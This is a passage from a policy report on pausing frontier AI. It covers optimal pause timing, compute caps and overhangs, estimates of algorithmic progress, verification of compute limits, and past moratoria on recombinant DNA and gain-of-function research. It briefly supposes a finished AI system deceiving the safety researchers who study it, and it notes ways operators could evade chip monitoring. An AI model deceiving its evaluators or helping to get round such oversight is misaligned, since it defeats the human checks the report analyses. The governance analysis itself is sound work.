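| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
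| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays mostly occur when risk falls at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if progress is slow and soon becomes unnecessary if progress is very fast. Some of the entries depend heavily on the model's other assumptions. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is zero, but it rises to 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It returns to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it. A government couldn't base a law on a figure that changes this much with assumptions nobody can check.

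Bostrom's advice on when to pause depends less on these choices. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to deploy, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, then 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. The best pause usually starts once the system is ready and lasts a few months to a few years. In many scenarios he would speed up earlier development to reach that stage sooner. However, both the early burst of progress and the rates are assumptions. If the finished system could deceive the people studying it, safety research might make no progress in those first months.

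He also models a pause that responds to evidence. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails a given test 30% of the time. They launch early after a run of passes and keep working after repeated failures. Compared with the best fixed-length pause, this policy pushes the average launch back from 1.3 years to 3.2 in one scenario and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years at slightly higher risk. The policy does better than a fixed-length pause in all eight scenarios, though never by more than 4% on his measure of welfare, partly because he assumes infrequent tests that can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. This favours making the relaxation of a pause depend on test results rather than on a date alone, provided officials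 actually act on the results.

### The chance that a pause goes wrong

All these calculations assume that somebody can choose the launch date. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a real pause could fail. It might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. An exemption for national security could push the work into military laboratories, where outsiders see less of it. A brief moratorium could also become a permanent ban.

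A delay might become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always prefers to do it in a minute. A government can behave like this even if each official is consistent. The people in charge are seldom very old or very ill, so each new group may find it prudent to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would usually end the procrastination, but it might not if one country dominated the field or an international body had wide discretion over timing.

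Bostrom therefore sees different risks of permanence in three kinds of pause. A company that uses up its own lead to take extra precautions needs no new agency, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to outlive its purpose if it grows out of a popular movement against AI than if officials adopt it on technical grounds. A strictly enforced global ban carries the greatest risk of permanence because stopping development in every country, which makes the ban effective, also removes the competitive pressure that would end it.

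Bostrom doesn't estimate the probability of any of these failures, but his simplest model shows how likely a pause would have to be to become permanent before the gain from waiting disappeared. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, launching now gives people 700 more years on average, and waiting the best 9.4 years gives about 910. If a permanent ban leaves them with their original 40, a 24% chance of such a ban cancels the gain. With a starting risk of 20% and the same progress, the best pause is eight months and adds less than one year to the average life, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a permanent ban would cancel it. If safety work instead removed half the risk each year, it would take a chance of about 12%. Unless safety research is moving fast, a short pause against a moderate risk is therefore worthwhile only if it is almost certain to end.

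### Whose survival counts

Most published criticism of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns its values. In the discussion below the paper on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than years of healthy life. They also want their children to do well and the world to continue. He added that nobody asks the patient for consent in Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has written on AI risk for years, says he thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom does not discuss.

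Other commenters said the model leaves out some outcomes. AI might help a few people enslave the rest, which could be worse than death. Medical research without superintelligence might also lengthen lives, which would reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom does test the second possibility. In one scenario with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause grows from 6 years to 18 if ordinary death rates fall to the level he expects after a successful launch. He doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is.

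Bostrom replied that counting only existing people is one of several views he thinks deserve consideration, and that he does not endorse it as the whole truth. He added that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but most governments would still treat human extinction as much worse than everyone now alive dying at the end of their natural lives.

The choice of view matters so much because it determines how much is lost by waiting. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, asks what gives humanity as a whole the best chance of survival. On that view, a year's delay adds only that year's risk of extinction from other causes, which is far smaller than the 2.5% of people who die each year in Bostrom's model. Humanity should launch AGI once another year of safety work would improve its chances of survival by less than the year's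 background risk would reduce them. Suppose that background risk is 0.1% a year and safety work removes 10% of the AI risk annually. Humanity should then wait until the AI risk falls to about 1%, whereas Bostrom's formula allows a launch at 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the wait is about 38 years instead of 9. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept worse odds.

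### Could slower growth be more dangerous?

The background danger in Binder's model comes from sources such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and exists whether or not anyone pauses AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) build a theory of economic growth around such dangers. They accept that faster progress may raise the risk in any given year, but argue that it usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

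Part of their reasoning is that faster growth shortens the time a society spends at a risky level of technology. If that level carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, a society that stays there for 50 years faces a total risk of about 9.5%, while one that passes through in 25 years faces a risk of under 5%. They also reason that as people get richer, they become willing to give up more for safety, because a little more consumption means less to them and a long future means more. Under good policy, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality. Faster growth brings the safer period forward.

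The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, criticises studies that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. If any dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, slower growth makes people poorer and less safe.

This is an argument against freezing technology in general, but a weaker one against pausing frontier AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration that affects all sectors alike, whereas a cap on large training runs would leave medicine, energy and much safety research free to advance. They also allow exceptions where policy fails badly enough, or where acceleration itself adds enough to the total risk. People who favour a pause would say that both exceptions apply to frontier AI.

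In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one critic disputed the argument that wealth leads to safety. The critic argued that countries spend on weapons and dangerous research because they fear being conquered, and that this fear does not fade as they get richer. This objection applies directly to AI, where each side is usually hurrying because of the other. Another participant warned against treating a simple model as strong evidence.

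How much speed matters depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes "state hazard", the danger of having a given system in the world for another month, from "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger one. Moving slowly to the next level of capability adds months of state hazard without changing the step hazard. A full pause removes the step hazard only until training resumes.

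In Gan's model, a delay can therefore make people safer only through the safety knowledge they gain in the meantime. In his main scenario, the danger halves every 2.9 months when a laboratory puts all its computing into safety research. Gan fitted that rate to the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and he stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If it doesn't reduce the danger at all, a pause in his model only adds exposure to it.

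### The size of the jump

Even a pause that produces useful knowledge can leave a compute overhang. How large would the jump at the end be? Suppose the stock of chips that a developer can use for a training run grows 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. Multiplying the two gives effective computing power, the amount a developer would have needed with the old methods to get the same result. It grows 7.5 times a year. Over two years:

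- chips: 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times;
- algorithms: 3 × 3 = 9 times;
- together: 6.25 × 9 ≈ 56 times.

For comparison, training GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much raw computing as training GPT-3, by common estimates. Both growth rates here are round figures, and measurements of algorithmic progress vary widely. If chips quadrupled each year instead, as Gan assumes, the total would grow 144-fold in two years.

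Without a cap, effective computing power also grows 56 times in two years, but through a series of models. How sudden the change is after a two-year freeze depends on whether they may keep training at the old size:

| Months from the start | No cap | Run size frozen, new models allowed | No new models at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 18 | 21 | 5.2 | 1 |
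| 24, before the limit ends | 56 | 9 | 1 |
| First full-size run afterwards | 56 | 56 | 56 |

The 56-fold jump is measured from the last model before the freeze. If companies keep training models at the frozen size, better methods will already have produced a 9-fold gain by the time the cap is lifted, and lifting it adds the remaining factor of 6.25. The whole jump comes at the end only if the pause halts all new models. A stricter pause therefore limits capability more while it lasts, but it leaves people with less experience of systems just below the one that follows.

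On these figures, the cap never puts developers ahead of where they would have been without it. Opponents of the cap object that developers would skip the intermediate models, so a fault that would have appeared in a model at 7.5 or 21 might first appear at 56, when it could do more harm. Bostrom counts this among the dangers of a pause, along with an extreme version in which the pause lasts until dangerous systems fit on consumer hardware and nobody can control them. The cap also allows two years of safety research, which may be worth the risk if the research can go well without the intermediate models, but much of that time is wasted if it needs them.

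The estimate of 56 also assumes that a cap changes nothing else. Companies buy chips partly in the hope of training better models, and a cap that might last for years makes them less attractive. Researchers may also find fewer new methods if they can't try them at full scale. Suppose chips grow only 1.5 times a year under the cap and algorithms improve only twofold. Lifting the cap after two years then produces a ninefold jump, which leaves the frontier far below the 56-fold gain it would have made without a cap.

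This reply has limits, because the chips that train models also run them for customers. If demand for existing AI tools stays strong, companies will keep building data centres and can switch them to training when the cap ends. A short freeze with a known expiry date might not slow investment at all, since a data centre planned today would open about when the cap lapsed. No government has yet capped frontier training, so nobody has seen which effect is larger. It would probably depend on how long investors expected the cap to last. This is awkward for the cap's designers, because companies have the most reason to stockpile for the end date when everyone trusts the cap to end on time.

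Governments could instead raise the limit in steps. If they doubled the permitted size of a run every three months after the two-year freeze, the limit would rise 16-fold in a year. By then, chips would have had three years of growth, a 15.6-fold increase, so the cap would stop binding after about twelve months. With algorithmic progress included, each three-month step would increase effective computing power about 2.6-fold, close to the increase over six months without a cap.

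This splits one jump into four, and a regulator can stop at each one if a new model behaves badly. It also requires enforcing the limit for a third year, while companies own enough hardware to ignore it. The steps must also outpace the growth in chips. If governments raised the cap by a factor of only 2.5 each year, the backlog would never shrink and the temporary limit would have no natural end.

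A developer need not use everything it has accumulated. Gan points out that a laboratory starting a year late, with four times the computing power, could follow its original path by giving capability research an eighth of its computing instead of half, and the rest could go to safety. Competition makes such restraint unlikely unless a rule requires it.

Steps and shares do nothing about a country that breaks the pause early. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start of a pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the frozen leader. Two years later it would need fewer than six months, because its stock of chips has kept growing while the leader's position has not changed. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so deterring a breach takes more monitoring. In his example, both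 countries gain enough to keep the agreement going for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and assume that computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. If the cap slowed investment, or if the agreement also limited chip production, the time to respond would shrink more slowly.

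## Technical studies: how a cap weakens and what enforcing it requires

Gan's model shows how time helps a country that wants to break a pause. A compute cap also weakens over time even when everybody obeys it. Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, so the systems permitted under the cap keep improving.

### What a fixed cap allows after two years

Suppose better methods divide the computing needed for a given result by g every year. After t years, a developer who keeps to a cap of C operations can build a system that would once have taken

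C × gᵗ

operations. To hold capability where it was, the authority would have to lower the cap to C ÷ gᵗ.

If the cap is the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a run at the cap after two years achieves what would have taken g² times as much computing at the start. That is 9 times as much if g is 3, 36 times if g is 6, and 3,600 times if g is 60.

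| Yearly gain (g) | Old-method equivalent of a 10²⁵ run after two years | Cap needed to hold capability level | H100 chips that reach the lowered cap in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 270 |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 3 |

The last column again assumes that chips run at 40% of peak speed, so reaching the original cap takes about 9,600 chips. To hold capability constant, the authority would have to halve the cap every seven or eight months if g is 3, and every two months if g is 60.

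Even without a cap, AI models have improved at a given level of training compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, compares GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025. The two took about the same amount of training compute, so a cap set at GPT-3's level in 2020 would have allowed both, yet the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

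### How fast do methods improve?

The usual figure for g is 3. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to pretrain a model of a given ability had fallen to about a third of its previous level each year since 2012. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated 3 in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about 4, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

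Other estimates are much higher. In 2025, Ho and a different group of colleagues estimated a gain of 6 times a year with their main method, and 10 or 20 with others. The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have drafted a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line implied a gain of 16 times a year, while an average using his own weights for the levels gave 60. His forecast for the following year was about 20.

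| Estimate | Yearly gain | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, forecast | 20 | 2 to 200 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The 2024 figure covers only pretraining. Developers have since gained a great deal from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Epoch AI lists individual post-training techniques that improved models as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would have. But companies publish little about how much compute post-training uses, so no estimate captures it fully.

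The data are also thin. Outsiders often have to guess how much computing an AI model took, and some trend lines rest on only a handful of models. One such line implied a gain of 30,000 times a year. More complex statistical techniques need fewer data points but stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that without this assumption the growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

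Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the computing. Distillation takes much less computing to reach a level already reached, but it doesn't take the small model past the larger one. The largest training runs have probably already exceeded 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a new cap of 10²⁵ would leave plenty of larger models to distill. Small developers might therefore approach today's frontier at something like MIRI's rate, while the frontier itself advanced much more slowly.

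A cap might change g. Experiments in MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from a few changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which current language models use. The Transformer was 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Most of the other improvements tested helped equally at every size, but together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

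If training runs stop growing, gains that depend on growth stop too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme model in which capability stagnates once computing stops increasing. In a less extreme case, only the improvements that don't depend on the size of the run would continue. If those improvements amount to a factor of ten over ten years, or about 1.26 a year, two years under the cap would be worth 1.6 times as much computing, compared with 9 times on the usual estimate.

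That is probably too low, because the MIT experiments left out post-training and didn't measure the effect of better data. They also used no more than 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers had to extrapolate to runs 100,000 times as large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also points out that researchers facing a long-lasting limit on computing might turn to developing methods that suit small runs, as academics with small budgets already do.

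AI systems that do research could push g up instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a world with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, in which AI does a growing share of research. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient at a fixed set of tasks accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. The fixed number of chips resembles a cap, but the model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, which a cap would make worse. The 49% figure is therefore probably too high for a world with a strict cap.

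An authority can't write a schedule of cuts into law if estimates of g run from 2 to 60. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should lower the cap whenever a model reaches a set level of performance with less compute than before. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. But such a panel would always be late. If g is 6 and the panel meets once a year, the cap allows almost six times as much as intended just before each meeting.

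### From large clusters to research

As the cap falls, it covers more people. One H100 running for a year performs about 1.3 × 10²² useful operations. If a dangerous system takes 10²⁵ operations to produce today, then after about six years at g = 3, or 20 months at g = 60, a single chip could produce one in a year. A single chip would run short of memory long before that, but a few dozen might not.

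Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. This used to be impractical because chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A limit on the size of each cluster is then less effective, and inspectors have to add up the computing used at sites that may have no visible connection.

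A cap on training also doesn't limit the computing power used to run a model afterwards. "Reasoning" models do better when they run for longer on a problem, so a developer can increase capability without further training. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. (He works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who criticised an indefinite pause in 2023.) If extra running time made a permitted model dangerous, the authority would also have to monitor the machines that run models, although running a model for a very long time might still need a large data centre.

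Governments that don't want to regulate ever smaller clusters can try to slow g by limiting research. Peter Barnett thinks they would probably need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. If he is right, a lasting cap has to restrict the work of people who own no large cluster.

### Registering the chips and gathering them together

Enforcement usually starts with hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that frontier developers need large amounts of computing, and that computing on this scale is detectable. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list 35 measures that a halt might use and grade the readiness of the technology for each as of mid-2025. Readiness was high for 15, medium for 12 and low for 8. "High" means only that no technical obstacle remains, so a measure can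 be graded high even if no government has tried it.

The same paper mentions that the design of a halt should consider reversibility, but none of the 35 measures is about winding down the others. Readers have to infer from how each measure works how easily a government could remove it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each advanced chip a cryptographic identifier at the factory. Under their scheme, a central register records who owns the chip, where it is and what the owner says it is for. Customs officers check shipments against the register, and auditors compare the entries with what they find on site. Parts of this existed in 2026. The United States already controlled exports of advanced chips, and manufacturers could track their own shipments. But some chips got past the controls. CNN reported in March 2026 that prosecutors had charged the co-founder of a technology company with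 diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. In June Peter Barnett was still urging governments to locate existing stocks and to require location tracking in the next generation of chips, so a worldwide register was only a proposal.

A legislature could abolish the register by repealing the duty to report. But the records would survive, and customs and intelligence services would have reason to keep them up to date, because the records help enforce export controls with or without a cap.

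Location tracking would be harder to remove. Barnett wants chips that work only if they can securely prove their location. If the body that checks the proofs closed, the chips would stop working. Before it closed, somebody would have to send out an update that switched the requirement off, and owners in every country would have to trust that update.

The next step is to move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. Most of the world's AI computing power is already in a fairly small number of large sites, though no law requires this. Barnett would discourage sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power over the internet instead. This would be cheap to start because it follows the existing market.

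The rule could end on a set date, but ownership would not quickly return to what it was before. A university that had given up its machines would need money, space and electricity to replace them. Companies that rent out computing would also profit from a rule that makes potential owners rent instead, and they would probably be the richest of those who might defend the controls after a pause.

### Checking what the chips do

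Inspectors in a monitored data centre have to confirm that the work its operator declares is real and within the rules, and that no chips are doing undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways of doing this. In principle, any one of them could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented.

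| Layer of verification | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | The chip keeps a protected log of its work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A device copies the data that chips exchange and compares it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors rerun parts of the declared work and check that the total matches the power used | Operators might disguise their code or data |
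| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Only the last three layers were close to ready in 2025. Some security features are already common in chips, but Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until engineers had made substantial progress. A year later, Peter Barnett wrote that methods for distinguishing training from inference still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and had to withstand attacks by governments.

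Other devices could enforce a limit as well as detect a breach. The offline licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe could run on existing chips after a software update, perhaps within a year, but well-funded attackers might tamper with them. The basic idea is not new, since Intel already sells processors with features it can activate remotely. A more secure design would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. Each result would carry a receipt for the computing used to produce it, so an auditor could add up the receipts for a finished model. These boxes are still only a concept and would take several years to develop.

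Until then, governments would have to use cruder methods. If rival governments don't trust the monitoring, Barnett suggests as a last resort that they switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. This is easy to verify, but people would lose the AI services they already use. So a halt that begins before the finer tools are ready might be much harsher than its designers intended.

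All six layers are meant for operations that use thousands of chips for months. If g is 6, the cluster that matters shrinks from thousands of chips to a few hundred within two years. Baker and colleagues' methods might therefore be ready only after the cap had fallen below the scale they were designed for. Cost matters too, because in Gan's example, doubling the cost of monitoring makes an agreement between the leading country and its follower unworkable from the start.

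The choice of technology affects how easily enforcement could end. Technicians can unplug a network tap or a power meter, but a feature inside a chip lasts as long as the chip does. Licensing has the same problem as location tracking. An authority that closed would need to issue a final licence with no limit, and it might fail to do so out of anger or carelessness.

Whoever holds the keys would gain from keeping the system. A government could use it to switch off a foreign company's chips in a trade dispute. Chipmakers might be able to charge customers to unlock chips they had already bought. Baker and colleagues saw some of this danger and proposed requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make abuse harder, but if the same parties must also approve the system's removal, one of them could veto it.

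### Inspectors and limits on research

Inspectors need little new technology. Barnett and colleagues rate both periodic visits to data centres and permanent monitoring of them highly, and Peter Barnett has suggested resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. In 2026 this was only a proposal for AI, but it had good precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust of each other.

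Inspections are also among the easier controls to stop, because a government can end the inspectors' access. The inspection agency and the firms that prepare companies for its visits would lose work and would probably object. Foreign governments may care more, because they learn from regular visits how far a rival has progressed. They might want inspections to continue after the cap ends, and the host government could agree if it learned as much in return.

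Research limits are the hardest to define. Barnett and colleagues would ban some research into better algorithms, track where leading researchers live and who employs them, and monitor the computers they use. They rate readiness as high for tracking people but only medium for defining the forbidden research. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme that hired many of them might be noticed. A programme would not need to hire them if AI systems could do the research themselves.

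One of the plans in the same paper is meant to avoid most of this. It would halt production of new AI chips, which rivals can check with satellite pictures and electricity records. Barnett and colleagues say that such a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on research. That seems doubtful on the usual estimate of g = 3, because ten years of better methods would let the existing chips do the work of about 59,000 times as many. Their claim could still hold if most progress depends on larger runs.

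Parliament could lift a research ban in a day, and scientists could publish again the next morning, but some of the ban's effects would last. Some scientists would have changed fields, and students would have chosen other subjects. Laboratories that had kept earlier discoveries secret would start ahead of everyone else, and would benefit from the ban for as long as it kept newcomers out. Security services would keep what they had learned about who works on what.

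A research ban would also make it harder for the authority to know how much a training run at the compute limit can now achieve, because it learns this by watching researchers improve their methods. Without that research, it would have to run its own secret experiments or guess.

### Does slowing AI need the same machinery as halting it?

Many people who oppose a halt would accept a slower pace. Peter Barnett argues that governments need largely the same enforcement infrastructure to slow or steer AI as to stop it. In each case, a country has to know who is training what and convince its rivals that it is keeping to the rule.

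This argument is most convincing for agreements between rivals. An inspector who can confirm that a run stayed under 10²⁵ operations can also confirm that it stayed under 10²⁶. The argument is less convincing within one country, where a government that wants a few known companies to wait 60 days before using a new model could rely on their reports, with whistleblowers and heavy fines as a check. Barnett accepts that governments content with much less certainty have less need of his measures, and gives legal liability as an example.

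Where he is right, a limit can change much more easily than the system that enforces it. A country might move from a halt to slow development by changing one number, without dismantling anything. It could also build the system to slow AI and later use it for a halt, without the long debate that a new inspectorate would normally provoke. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would be a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development". They expect that controlling dangerous systems after release would require far more intrusive measures.

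### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

*The Closing Window*, which Barnett presented at a workshop in 2026, examines whether governments that wanted to restrain AI in future would still be able to. It starts from the regime in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which would halt dangerous development but let people keep using existing AI. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such a regime much harder or impossible, and rates how difficult each would be to undo.

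| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; training of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult (6) | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research limits; public dependence on AI and support for it; geopolitical change |
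| Reversible (4) | Subversion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; weak deterrence |

The ratings are Barnett's judgement. He gives no scoring rule, survey or probabilities, and his institute favours a halt, but he explains the reasoning behind most of the 15 and shows how they affect one another. One of the 15 is the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, and in his scheme eight of the others could lead directly to it. He defines such a model broadly enough to include one that can "substantially aid" the development of a harmful successor. Barnett assumes that no such model has been trained yet, but AI companies already report that their systems speed up research, so whether he is right depends on what counts as substantial.

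Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult", which fits chips that a government has hidden in a few buildings, since its leaders could change their minds and declare them again. "Almost impossible" would better fit widespread ownership, which Barnett says "might be effectively irreversible". Old chips do wear out, which should help if officials can track new ones. But better methods make each surviving chip more useful for training, and at g = 3 a chip is 243 times as useful after five years as when it was new.

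The rating of "almost impossible" for reversing algorithmic progress is right about knowledge, since nobody can make the world forget a published method. But governments can still restrain AI by lowering the cap and monitoring smaller clusters, at a growing cost, until ordinary computers are enough to train the models the cap is meant to prevent. How soon that happens depends on how fast algorithms improve (g) and how many of the gains disappear when training runs stop growing. It could take a couple of years or much longer than a decade.

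Barnett is more optimistic about the political influence of AI companies, which he rates as reversible. He gives no reason for this, and much of what he says suggests the opposite. He expects the companies to grow richer and more powerful, to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own systems to persuade the public. Voters have sometimes turned against powerful industries, so he may be right. But a company that rents out most of the world's computing could resist a cap before it starts. Once the rules had pushed every small buyer to rent from it, the company could also resist their repeal.

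## Case histories: moratoria on other technologies

Scientists and governments have halted other technologies and said the halt was temporary. Five of the best-known cases had very different outcomes. Biologists who stopped some genetic experiments in 1974 agreed within seven months on how to resume them, but a ban on commercial whaling that governments promised to review by 1990 is still in force.

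### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. They copied it by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance, or carry genes from a tumour virus into people.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for resisting antibiotics or making toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories set no end date, but asked colleagues to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

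They did set a date for the next step, an international meeting early in 1975. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to run experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. They admitted that they had few data and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

Nobody could enforce the request. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all complied. Their compliance is hard to confirm because nobody inspected the laboratories, but a biologist who ignored the request would have had great difficulty publishing the results.

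The meeting took place on time, from 24 to 27 February 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre in California (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). About 150 scientists attended and agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories, or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous would have to wait. On 23 June 1976, 23 months after the letter, NIH issued guidelines that bound the laboratories it funded and prohibited six kinds of experiment.

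The halt had never covered research into whether the fears were justified. In a maximum-security laboratory, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin ran the most direct test. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice, which didn't become infected. As such evidence came in, NIH exempted about a third of experiments from its guidelines, starting in January 1979, and then moved most routine work to the lowest level of precaution. In 1982 its advisers considered making the guidelines voluntary, but NIH kept a simplified version compulsory.

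In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month halt on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT, and later extended it. During the halt, a board of local residents, most with no training in the field, questioned scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the work resume under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, and the council agreed in February 1977.

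The 1976 guidelines also made each institution set up a biosafety committee, and those committees still exist. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the nearly 50-year-old guidelines with a policy that covers natural disease-causing agents and toxins as well as altered DNA, while removing red tape for low-risk work. Under the draft, institutions would stop filing yearly updates about their committees but would need NIH to approve a written assurance every four years (NIH, 2026, table of changes). So the restrictions on recombinant DNA became much lighter within about six years, but the committees set up to apply them may soon supervise more kinds of research than ever.

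### Gain-of-function research

Forty years after Berg's letter, American officials halted gain-of-function research, which alters a virus or other agent to give it new or stronger properties, and took much longer to let it resume. In 2011, two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The outcry led flu researchers to announce a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, which they ended a year later.

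After several accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding on 17 October 2014 for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier to spread, in mammals. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials allowed six months for expert advice and three more to write the policy, and aimed to finish within a year. The head of a funding agency could make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security.

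NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect, according to answers the U.S. Government (2014) published that November. Contract work stopped, while scientists with existing grants were asked to stop voluntarily. By the end of the pause, NIH's director counted 21 halted projects, ten of which had received exceptions.

The advisers took 19 months to report instead of six, and officials then took another 19 months instead of three. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department spent the rest of the year turning it into a review procedure. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December, after 38 months. The delay had few consequences for officials, because the pause continued if they missed their target and only about twenty research projects suffered.

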